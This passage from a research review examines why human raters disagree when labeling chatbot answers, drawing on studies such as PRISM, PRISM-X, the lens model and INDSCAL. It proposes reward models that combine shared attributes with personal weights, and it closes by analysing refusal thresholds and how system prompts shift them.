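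Pairs of readers preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers estimated how much weight each reader gave to five story qualities and found clear differences. For example, two readers relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the five. The study suggests that readers disagreed largely because they weighed these qualities differently.

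But the readers also disagreed about the qualities themselves. Agreement ranged from 52.1% for narrative complexity to 59.2% for empathy, which is close to the figure for overall preference. Even if every reader had used the same weights, they would still have disagreed often. The contrast with Cao and colleagues' human cases is striking:

| Study | Overall agreement | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
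| Cao and colleagues, 21 selected disagreement cases | 57.6% | 92.8% |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, 60 story pairs | 51.9% | 52.1% to 59.2% |

The results most likely differ because Cao and colleagues selected pairs with obvious differences, while the readers compared closely matched stories on qualities that require interpretation. The readers also couldn't call a tie, so some of their answers may have been guesses.

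The study gives two reasons to doubt that guessing was widespread, though neither is conclusive. Most readers' overall choices closely matched their choices on at least one quality, and all seven readers agreed on three of the pairs. But a reader who picked a favorite at random and then called it more engaging would also look consistent, and random choices would produce about one unanimous pair in 60. The weights are also imprecise because each reader made only 60 choices.

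### Showing raters new information

A stronger test gives raters new information and asks them to judge again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. The raters could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason supported its label.

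In one example, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per copy for an advertising insert, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater misread the price as 5 dollars and marked the second sentence as true, but rejected this label in the second round. Another marked it as false because the text said cents. That rater later rejected their own label too, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two other raters still found the reason acceptable.

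The raters upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. After the researchers removed those that raters no longer supported, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from about 1.8 to 1.5. So some of the disagreement came from mistakes that raters could recognize, but much of it remained.

The 11.4% of reasons that raters did not uphold can't be attributed to misperception alone, because no comparison group judged the labels again without seeing other people's reasons. Some raters may have changed their minds over the month. The remaining differences may partly reflect thresholds, since *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the same four raters used the three labels in different proportions. The task also had no attributes to weigh against each other, so the result may not apply to preferences between chatbot answers.

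In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguished two reasons a group's judgment can be uncertain. Each person may be unsure, which they call ambiguity, or people may be individually sure but disagree. They tested a different remedy for each, using ratings of word similarity and the toxicity of online comments. They added context to ambiguous items, and they had a new group discuss the items people disagreed about and write guidelines for judging them.

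Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, ambiguity fell with context by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, disagreement fell with the guidelines by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Items selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to average when measured again, so context and the guidelines may not account for all of these reductions.

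Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. More information can make people more confident in their own views without making them agree. The effect of the guidelines is harder to interpret, because guidelines can correct a misunderstanding but can also tell people which standard to apply. For example, raters could agree more after reading that insults aimed at public figures count as toxic, without any change in their perceptions or values.

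### Factual, stylistic and safety judgments

On factual tasks, differences in perception are probably the main cause of disagreement. AI judges that chose different winners often disagreed about which answer was correct, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Priorities can still matter when both raters recognize an error but only one considers it minor.

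Disagreements about style more likely come from priorities when the quality is easy to see, such as an answer's length or its use of headings. Raters may perceive less visible qualities, such as authenticity or engagement, quite differently. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) found a similar but smaller contrast outside style. Its six reviewers agreed 87% of the time about attributes of a user's message, but 78% of the time about clinical properties of the model's response, which required more interpretation. Zhang and colleagues, who assigned causes of disagreement by reading answers, grouped both kinds of quality under style, so their categories can't show how much of the disagreement about style came from priorities.

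Safety judgments are the hardest to divide into perception and priorities. The two AI judges agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of the cases where both gave a consistent judgment, but those were only 5% of all cases, probably because most answers weren't noticeably harmful. People agree about some aspects of harm much more than others. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech data, chance-corrected agreement among human raters was 0.81 on whether a comment was respectful, 0.55 on whether it dehumanized people, and 0.66 on whether it was hate speech overall. The raters therefore differed in what they saw in each comment, not only in how they weighed its parts. The psychiatrists' reasons also suggest a mixture, because the psychiatrists applied different standards and may have imagined different users.

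## Are raters' priorities stable enough to model one by one?

A separate reward for each rater is worth building only if the rater's priorities are stable and a developer can estimate them from the few labels one person provides. Psychologists have estimated individuals' priorities from their judgments since the 1950s, and developers can apply many of the same methods to preference data.

### Recovering one rater's weights

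The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model, in which people infer hidden qualities from visible cues. His student Kenneth Hammond used it to study how clinicians draw on the information in front of them, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a typical study, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live. The researchers could then compare these estimates with the patients' actual survival times.

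The usual statistical version, given in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, has one equation for the true outcome and one for the judge:

Y_true = Σ β_k X_k + ε

Y_j = Σ β_jk X_k + ε_j

X_k is the value of cue k, β_k measures how the cue relates to the true outcome, and β_jk measures how much judge j relies on it. The ε terms cover everything the cues don't explain. Many chatbot answers have no true outcome to predict, so only the second equation applies. Estimating its weights from a person's repeated judgments is called policy capturing.

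Suppose rater 9 scores four answers that differ only in length and format. The short plain answer gets 40, the long plain one 60, the short one with a list 50 and the long one with a list 70. Length adds 20 points and a list adds 10, so these are the rater's weights. If rater 9 had said that format matters more than length, that claim would not match the scores. According to Chen and colleagues, studies that compare the weights people report with the weights inferred from their judgments find that people have real but partial insight into their own judgments.

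Like other weights estimated from choices, captured weights can mix perception with priorities.

### Shared taste, personal taste and noise

Researchers can also ask how much of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting personal differences. They write the score that rater j gives item i on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ + s_i + b_j + p_ij + e_ijt

Here μ is the overall average, s_i is how much people in general like item i, and b_j is rater j's tendency to give high or low scores. Personal taste, p_ij, is rater j's lasting departure from the shared view of item i, and e_ijt is occasion noise. The variance components are the variances of these terms.

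Suppose rater 10 scores answer A 24 points above answer B on one day and 16 points above it on another. Rater 11 puts A 4 points ahead on the first day and 4 points behind on the second. The average lead across all four comparisons is 10 points, which is shared taste. Rater 10's average is 20 and rater 11's is 0, so personal taste adds 10 points for rater 10 and subtracts 10 for rater 11. Each day's lead also differs from that rater's average by 4 points, which is occasion noise. With only the first day's scores, we couldn't tell personal taste from noise.

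Large differences between people's ratings can be mostly noise. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalyzed ratings of how pleasant 55 people found various odors. After subtracting each rater's average and each odor's average, 68% of the variance remained. But when people smelled the same odor again, the remainders from the two ratings correlated at only 0.31. Lasting personal taste therefore accounted for about 21% of the variance (0.31 × 68%), and noise for about 47%.

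Variance components measure how much people differ, but not in what way. For example, two people may both like friendly answers, but to different degrees, or one may like them while the other dislikes them.

### Shared dimensions with personal weights

INDSCAL, short for "individual differences scaling", is a method that J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970 for judgments of how similar things are. It places every item at a position on a few dimensions that everyone shares, and gives each person their own weight for each dimension. The distance that person j perceives between items A and B is

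d_j(A, B) = √(Σ w_jk (x_Ak − x_Bk)²)

where x_Ak is A's position on dimension k and w_jk is the person's weight. Suppose three answers have these positions on (length, friendliness): A is at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 2).

| Person | Weights (length, friendliness) | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | √(4 × 9) = 6 | √(1 × 4) = 2 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | √(1 × 9) = 3 | √(4 × 4) = 4 |

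Person 1 finds answer A more like answer C, and person 2 finds it more like answer B, although they agree about how long and how friendly each answer is.

Similarity judgments don't show which end of a dimension a person prefers. In quality judgments, the sign of a weight matters as well as its size, because a negative weight on friendliness means the person prefers less of it.

### Faces, artworks, photographs and jokes

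Higashi tested whether people differ only in the size of their weights or also in the sign. The study compared four models, each more flexible than the one before:

| Model | What can differ between people |
|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing |
| D1 | The size of each weight, but not its sign |
| D2 | The size and sign of each weight, and how the dimensions combine |
| D3 | The same as D2, plus a personal adjustment for each item |

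The main comparison used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, who had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Higashi trained each model on most of the raters and tested it on the rest. For each rater in the test group, the model estimated four numbers describing their taste from a few of their judgments, then predicted their other judgments.

Twenty judgments were often enough to beat a prediction from other people's average. The table shows results for D1:

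| Judgments | Number used | Measure | Other people's average | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 20 | Correlation | 0.590 | 0.622 |
| Which of three faces is the odd one out | 20 | Accuracy | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Quality of artworks | 20 | Correlation | 0.435 | 0.523 |
| Funniness of jokes | 20 | Correlation | 0.341 | 0.381 |
| Quality of photographs | 100 | Correlation | 0.476 | 0.497 |

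In another task, people arranged faces on a screen, placing them close together if their personalities seemed similar. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.299 for the shared model. For D1, it was 0.333 after ten arrangements, 0.337 after 20 and still only 0.338 after 40. But each arrangement gave 3 to 28 distances between its three to eight faces, so it carried much more information than one choice between two answers.

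The estimates of each person's taste were moderately stable. They agreed fairly well between two parts of the same session, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77, but less well with a later session, at 0.49. Personal weights also helped more for people whose own judgments were more consistent.

For faces, D1 was generally sufficient. Allowing weights to change sign improved predictions slightly in two face datasets and hardly at all in the others. That comparison can miss reversals, because D1 can partly fit them by learning two versions of a dimension. So Higashi also estimated each rater's weights directly. Among 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces, nobody's weights, taken overall, pointed the opposite way from the group's.

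With artworks, by contrast, the 553 raters in the main art dataset varied mostly in how much they liked abstract or figurative work, and 28% were on the opposite side from the group's average. The raters' weights formed a single broad hump, so the 28% weren't a separate group. The average was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and in a bell curve with that average, about 27% of people would fall on the other side of zero.

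The size of this tail depended on who was judging. In a second sample, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1% had weights that pointed the opposite way overall, compared with 9.6% in the first sample, and personal weights improved the correlation over the shared model by 0.028, compared with 0.123. Higashi cut the first sample down to the size of the second and still found a gain of about 0.1, so the number of raters doesn't explain the difference. The samples differed in culture, age and recruitment, so the data can't show which of these mattered.

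People can agree weakly without wanting opposite things. They agreed least about jokes, but allowing reversals improved predictions there by less than 0.01. In one of the two photograph datasets, 29% of raters were on the opposite side of the main dimension, preferring still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and buildings that most people liked. In the other, allowing reversals made little difference.

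Higashi didn't test AI outputs and formed the hypotheses partly after seeing some of the data. The dependence on the sample is another reason not to apply the 28% to chatbot answers.

### Why reversals matter for pooling

Suppose three raters give friendliness weights of 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. All three prefer the friendlier of two otherwise identical answers, so a reward model that pools their labels gets the strength of their preferences wrong but the direction right. It can still fail on trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and detail that divided raters 1 and 3.

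Now suppose the weights are 3, 2 and −1. The average is about 1.3, so training will make answers friendlier for everyone, including the third rater, who prefers less friendly ones.

### What people say they want from AI

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM data to look for lasting priorities in people's judgments of AI outputs. Before talking to any model, 1,396 people said how much seven attributes mattered to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then scored 29,347 answers, so the researchers could compare one person's scores for different answers to the same prompt.

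Stated priorities predicted these scores under some measures of the attributes but not others. The researchers first counted features of the text, using numbers and capitalized words for factuality and cautious phrases for safety. The second measure was how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The third combined the text features in whatever way best predicted people's perceptions.

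| How the researchers measured the attributes | Average effect of stated importance |
|---|---|
| Text features | 0.00 |
| Text features combined to predict perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 |

The effect is the change in an attribute's weight, in points on the 100-point scale, when its stated importance rises by one standard deviation. The results from text features alone are more likely due to poor measurement than to people not knowing what they want. For example, the count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer.

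The 0.85 also seems to reflect particular attributes and not just a general liking for good models. When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average effect fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right attribute in the same kind of analysis. But 0.85 is small next to the 52 points that typically separated a person's highest and lowest scores for the same prompt. The measure also describes whole models, not individual answers, and participants who chose a model's answers tended to rate them high on all seven attributes or low on all seven.

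Length, which the survey never asked about, had the largest weight of any feature. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. In the lens model's terms, people may have used length as a cue to quality, so its large weight doesn't show that they wanted long answers.

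### Stable weights that are hard to estimate

People differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences persisted across their conversations. On a standardized scale, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people have a negative weight and would usually prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. That share would be much smaller than for artworks, but it might be larger for today's chatbots, because the models in PRISM had instructions to stay under 50 words.

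Five of the 12 text features showed lasting differences of this kind after correction for multiple tests. For most features, however, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Raters gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

With a median of six conversations per person, the data were too noisy to show any one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. The lasting differences could still be real, because in simulations with real differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was only 0.044.

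A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. If one half of the data has reliability ρ, then k times as much data has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.044 and k = 2, the reliability of the length weight estimated from all six or so conversations is about 0.08. Reaching 0.5, where half the variation in the estimates reflects real differences, would take k ≈ 22, or about 60 conversations. A developer would probably need fewer conversations if the answers were chosen to differ mainly in length.

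This seems to conflict with Higashi's success with 20 judgments, since PRISM participants scored about 21 opening answers each. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. In most of Higashi's datasets, many people judged the same items for one quality, and the model had already learned from other people how tastes tend to vary. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts about different topics. Higashi also measured whether predictions improved, and predictions can improve even when the individual weights are uncertain.

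But personal information did little for predictions in PRISM either. A pooled model put 65.8% of new pairs of answers in the order that the person's scores implied. Chen and colleagues then tried to improve on this:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
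| Add stated priorities, using other people's perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add personal weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Out of 10,000 pairs, the best personal information would put about 13 more in the right order, and the better pooled model about 111 more. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the scores themselves, but not the ordering.

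### Returning to the same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on the people who had supplied the data. In 2025 they re-recruited 530 participants from the 2023 PRISM study, across 52 countries. When shown what they had written then about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and 47% chose to edit theirs, mostly in small ways.

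The researchers trained two versions of a small open model on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. The other also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it used when talking to that person. Participants talked to these two versions, the original model, and models given a written description of the participant, and compared them without knowing which was which.

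| Model | Chosen as the best first answer | Score after the conversation, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement in scores. The personalized model scored a further 1.46 points higher, a statistically significant lead. Its lead in first choices was only borderline significant, and after whole conversations there was no clear difference in how often people ranked each model first. Still, the personalized model's extra points came from two-year-old ratings, which suggests that some of what it had learned about individuals remained true.

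Kirk and colleagues had thought that training one model on pooled feedback from people with conflicting preferences might make it worse for each of them. They suggest that this didn't happen because most people's preferences overlap. Another possibility is that the pooled model was already somewhat personalized. People with different preferences often ask about different things, so a model can learn which style suits which kind of prompt without data on who wrote each prompt.

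Answer length also explains part of the results. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the original, and every additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The models with written descriptions wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of their poor performance. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant lead over the original, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The personal codes therefore seem to have captured something besides a preference for longer answers.

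### Who gains from a small average?

Supporters of personalization can reply that the average gain can be small even if the people who need personalization most benefit a lot. Someone with typical priorities gains nothing from a personal reward model, because the pooled one already suits them. If 5% of people received the whole 0.13-point gain in accuracy, each would gain 2.6 points. If 10% of the *PRISM-X* participants accounted for the whole 1.46-point lead, each would have scored the personalized model about 15 points higher.

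Higashi's results for artworks show that gains can be uneven in this way. Allowing reversed weights improved the correlation by 0.009 for the quarter of raters with the least reversal and by 0.035 for the quarter with the most. Personal weights also helped most when other people's average ratings of two artworks were almost equal. In those cases, the average predicted which one a person preferred only 51% of the time, while D1 was right 62% of the time. For jokes, accuracy rose from 50% to 54%.

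A developer still has to find the people who would benefit. Higashi identified reversals from several hundred ratings per person. After six conversations, the reliability of a person's estimated length weight is about 0.08, so when an estimate looks unusual, the true weight is on average only 8% as far from the mean. Using the wrong weights for someone can also predict worse than using the population average. When Higashi predicted people's face arrangements with another person's weights, the average correlation was 0.259, compared with 0.302 for the population average and 0.352 for their own weights.

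Asking raters directly may be a better way to find their priorities, if the question is concrete. In PRISM, participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Judging by the size of the effect across conversations, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length a weight of about zero, instead of the usual 5.56 points. Chen and colleagues' automatic rules found such requests from only 7% of participants, but missed most of the requests a human reader would have recognized.

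## What a reward model should pool, correct and preserve

Labels vary for several reasons, and no single treatment suits them all. Averaging removes random variation in a rater's answers, but it also hides minority tastes and leaves shared mistakes in place. Keeping every rater's labels preserves both the minority tastes and the mistakes. A developer who can tell the causes apart, even roughly, can treat each one differently.

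### A treatment for each source

Occasion noise, the random variation in a rater's scores for the same answer, is the simplest case. Averaging n scores divides its variance by n and discards nothing of value. When a developer wants to estimate a rater's priorities, a new pair of answers averages out noise as well as a repeat does, and it also shows how the rater handles a different trade-off. Developers therefore need repeats mainly to measure the noise.

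Raters with low sensitivity need either less weight or help, such as search results, more time or shorter answers. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater's vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. Rater A, who was right about 84% of outputs, gets a weight of 1.66, and rater C, who was right about 69%, gets 0.80, so A's vote should count about twice as much. But the weights should apply only to judgments of the attribute in question. A rater who misses false claims should have less say in whether an answer is accurate, but the same say in how much accuracy matters. A single reliability parameter β_j would reduce the rater's say in both.

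When raters share a misperception, collecting more votes only reinforces it, so the correction has to come from outside, such as from a fact-check, a specialist or a test of whether code runs. Factual accuracy and final-answer correctness probably need outside correction most, because the AI judges that Cao and colleagues studied often disagreed about these two qualities when they chose different winners.

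Scores from different raters need adjusting before anyone compares them, because one person's 60 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models rater j's score for an answer as

score = a_j + m_j × r + noise

Here r is the reward from a shared model, a_j is the rater's baseline, and m_j is how many points the rater adds per unit of reward. Estimates from a few scores are unreliable, so Raj moves each one toward the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

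shrunk estimate = ω_j × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (average)

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V_j is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If τ² = 4 and V_j = 12, then ω_j = 0.25, and an estimate that is 8 above the average moves to 2 above it. As the rater supplies more scores, V_j falls and the estimate moves less.

For 1,394 PRISM raters, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everybody, 23.7 with a separate adjustment for each rater and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the improvement came from the baselines. The adjustment did not change the order of the answers, so the model ranked 68% of pairs correctly with or without it. It therefore matters when a developer averages scores across raters or trains on the size of a difference, but not when a developer only needs to know which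 answer a rater liked more. It can also remove a real preference, because a rater with a low baseline may dislike most of what chatbots write rather than be strict.

Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of things that raters label: content that anyone can observe, such as a word count; patterns that guidelines can mostly define; and judgments that depend on a person's beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. They treat disagreement about a word count as error but want to keep disagreement about sexism. If raters disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the developer can ask more specific questions, such as whether an answer solves the problem and, separately, whether it is thorough.

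New instructions won't help if the user's request is ambiguous, because the chatbot will face the same ambiguity later. In the Malaysian example from Chua and colleagues, a developer who marked 1963 as an error would discard a valid reading of "independence". It would be better to reward answers that explain both dates or ask which event the user means.

If these steps work, the remaining differences between raters are mostly in their priorities. The developer can preserve those differences with personal rewards, or settle them by a rule that others can inspect, such as averaging everyone's weights or protecting the worst-off group.

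### Shared attributes and personal weights

A reward model that follows these principles could have the form

r_j(x, y) = w_j·φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of estimated attributes of answer y to prompt x, such as its accuracy and detail. The estimates are the same for everyone, while the priorities w_j belong to rater j. An ordinary reward model also multiplies weights by features, as Liu and colleagues explain, but its features are often thousands of unnamed numbers from inside a language model.

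Personal weights are hard to interpret when the features are unnamed. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that a model that learns both features and weights from choices can mix its features together, change the weights to compensate, and predict exactly the same choices, so nobody can say that a particular weight is the one for accuracy. Attribute ratings give each feature a fixed meaning, which also makes it possible to correct the feature with outside evidence.

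Training would take four steps:

1. Train φ on raters' attribute ratings, after adjusting for scale use and giving more weight to raters who judge that attribute well.
2. Correct φ with reference items wherever an attribute has a checkable answer.
3. Estimate each rater's priorities from their choices, using the attributes as that rater perceived them.
4. Shrink each rater's estimated priorities toward the group average, w̄.

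The model then applies the shrunk priorities to the corrected attributes to predict how much rater j would like an answer. Step 3 has to use the rater's own perceptions because a rater who overlooks false claims would otherwise seem not to care about them.

Researchers already use shrinkage of this kind elsewhere. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part for image generation, and finds the split particularly useful when each user has compared only a few pairs. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for each user. In simulations, ranges designed to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. The simulated users followed the method's own assumptions, so real users' weights could be harder to estimate.

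### The three raters again

In the original example, answer A was detailed but contained a false claim, and answer B was short and correct. Rater 1 chose B, rater 2 missed the false claim and chose A, and rater 3 noticed it but chose A for the detail. The table shows which answer each kind of model would score higher for each rater.

| Model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A | A |
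| Fully personal reward | B | A | A |
| Shared attributes, personal weights | B | B | A |

A reward model trained on the majority vote scores A higher, so everyone gets the false claim. A fully personal reward model reproduces all three labels, including rater 2's mistake. After many such pairs, it would score responses as if rater 2 didn't mind false claims, and a chatbot trained on it would keep giving rater 2 false claims.

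The shared-attribute model uses a corrected difference of (−1, +1) in accuracy and detail. With rater 2's true priorities of (2, 1), the score is −2 + 1 = −1, so the model favors B. It gets this result only if the developer follows step 3. Fitting rater 2's choices to the corrected attributes would understate the weight on accuracy, as it did for the inattentive rater discussed earlier. If that weight fell from 2 to about 0.8, the score would be −0.8 + 1 = +0.2, and the model would favor A again.

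Rater 3 presents a different difficulty. The three raters' average priorities are about (1.67, 1.33), which gives a score of −0.33 and favors B. If the developer shrinks both of rater 3's weights by the same ω, rater 3's score becomes

ω × 1 + (1 − ω) × (−0.33) = −0.33 + 1.33ω

This is positive only if ω is above 0.25. In PRISM, the estimate of a person's weight on length had a reliability of about 0.08 after six conversations, and reliability plays the same role as ω. If the weights on accuracy and detail were as hard to estimate, the model would still favor B for rater 3 after six conversations and would need about 22 to favor A. The model can therefore correct rater 2's mistake with much less data than it needs to act on rater 3's taste.

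If the developer needs one reward for everyone, the average priorities also favor B, the opposite of the majority vote.

### Work that implements parts of the model

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a version with named features and personal weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each item with a few active features, on the differences between paired answers. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". With 32 features per dataset, about four of them active for any pair, their predictions reached an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model and 0.5 for chance.

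Movva and colleagues then looked for features that divide people in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The most divisive by far was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They personalized only this feature, starting from the average weight and updating it with up to 16 of a person's conversations. AUROC on the person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%. Choosing pairs of answers that differed strongly in format gave larger gains from the first few conversations than choosing pairs at random.

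They chose to personalize format partly because it is low-risk, whereas personalizing political content might give people only views they already hold. Their method doesn't correct raters' perceptions, but perceptions of format need little correction because almost anyone can see whether an answer has bullet points. They removed questions with objectively correct answers because the text representations they used probably don't capture correctness.

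Eldagla and colleagues tested personal weights more broadly and found no reliable benefit. Their model gives each person the population's weights plus a personal deviation. They fitted it to 200 Community Alignment raters, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. When they then set every deviation to zero, accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The deviations didn't help people with at least 200 comparisons either. For new users, adding a deviation estimated from five comparisons to the population's weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The population's weights alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points.

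Eldagla and colleagues also found no gain from personalization on PRISM, in line with the small gains other researchers report. They checked that their method could find personal preferences by adding an artificial one to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected similarly strong preferences, but it might have missed weaker ones. Movva and colleagues may have succeeded on the same dataset because they estimated one well-chosen weight per person, while Eldagla and colleagues' model had to find personal directions among thousands of unnamed numbers. A sensible developer would start with w̄·φ for everyone and add personal weights only for features on which people clearly differ.

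Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to predict a person's next choice from some of their earlier ones, which avoids fitting a new model for each person. As in r_j = w_j·φ, everyone shares the same features and each type of person has its own weights. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can fail on some people even with unlimited examples, because it has to use a fixed linear rule to infer the strength of a preference from yes-or-no choices, and the true relationship is curved.

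Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals 2u, where u is A's reward minus B's. For example, when u = 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, a ratio of 2. When u = 2, they are 0.76 and 0.19, a ratio of 4.

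In simulations with unfamiliar types of people, response times raised the simplified transformer's accuracy from 78% to 89%. For familiar types, accuracy fell from 94% to 88%. Sun and colleagues also used 42 people's choices between food gambles. With 16 example choices from people unlike those in the training data, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

Under the proof's assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression could still estimate a person's weights from choices alone, given enough varied choices. Response times may also be less informative for chatbot answers, since a rater can take a long time simply because an answer is long.

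### The choice that statistics cannot make

Even if the model estimates the probability that fulfilling a request would cause harm, a chatbot still needs a threshold for refusing. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the chatbot should refuse when the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a missed harm is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

A survey can show which ratio people favor, but someone still has to decide how to combine their answers. If half of them say 4 and half say 20, the average ratio is 12, which gives a threshold of about 8%. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives about 12%. Someone also has to decide whose answers count, and whether to give more weight to people who could suffer the harm than to people who find refusals annoying.

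Developers sometimes overrule raters altogether. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, users tended to vote against refusals even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the labels that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model on the modified data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no loss on other tests. The users could presumably see that one answer was harmful, so reversing their labels mainly overrode their preferences rather than correcting their perceptions.

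Developers can partly postpone the choice of threshold until after training. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 language models with eight families of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. Some prompts told the model to refuse unsafe requests, and some told it to answer directly when possible. The researchers counted a refusal as "yes, this is unsafe" and calculated sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) for each model and prompt.

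The prompts mainly moved the threshold, c. Prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that other factors in the analysis didn't explain, compared with 8.0% for sensitivity, d′. The average c was 0.302 with "refuse" prompts and 0.553 with "answer" prompts, and all 13 models were readier to refuse with the "refuse" prompts. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse without reliably improving d′. Sensitivity depended mostly on the model.

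We can translate these thresholds into errors for a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Best if a missed harm is this many times as bad as a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 82% | 7% | 48 |
| Answer | 74% | 4% | 26 |

The last column assumes that one request in 100 is unsafe. Whoever writes the prompt is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, between two views of how bad each error is. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest designing prompts around how bad harmful compliance is relative to needless refusal.

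This supports using training to improve the estimate of harm and setting the threshold in a separate, visible decision. But a prompt is an imprecise control, and training still determines the starting point. The evidence is also weaker for the three most advanced models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's on 69% of 105 examples.

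### Who rates and how developers combine the ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, show how these decisions affect a model's behavior. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven language models on different selections of the ratings and had another language model score their outputs.

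Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's.

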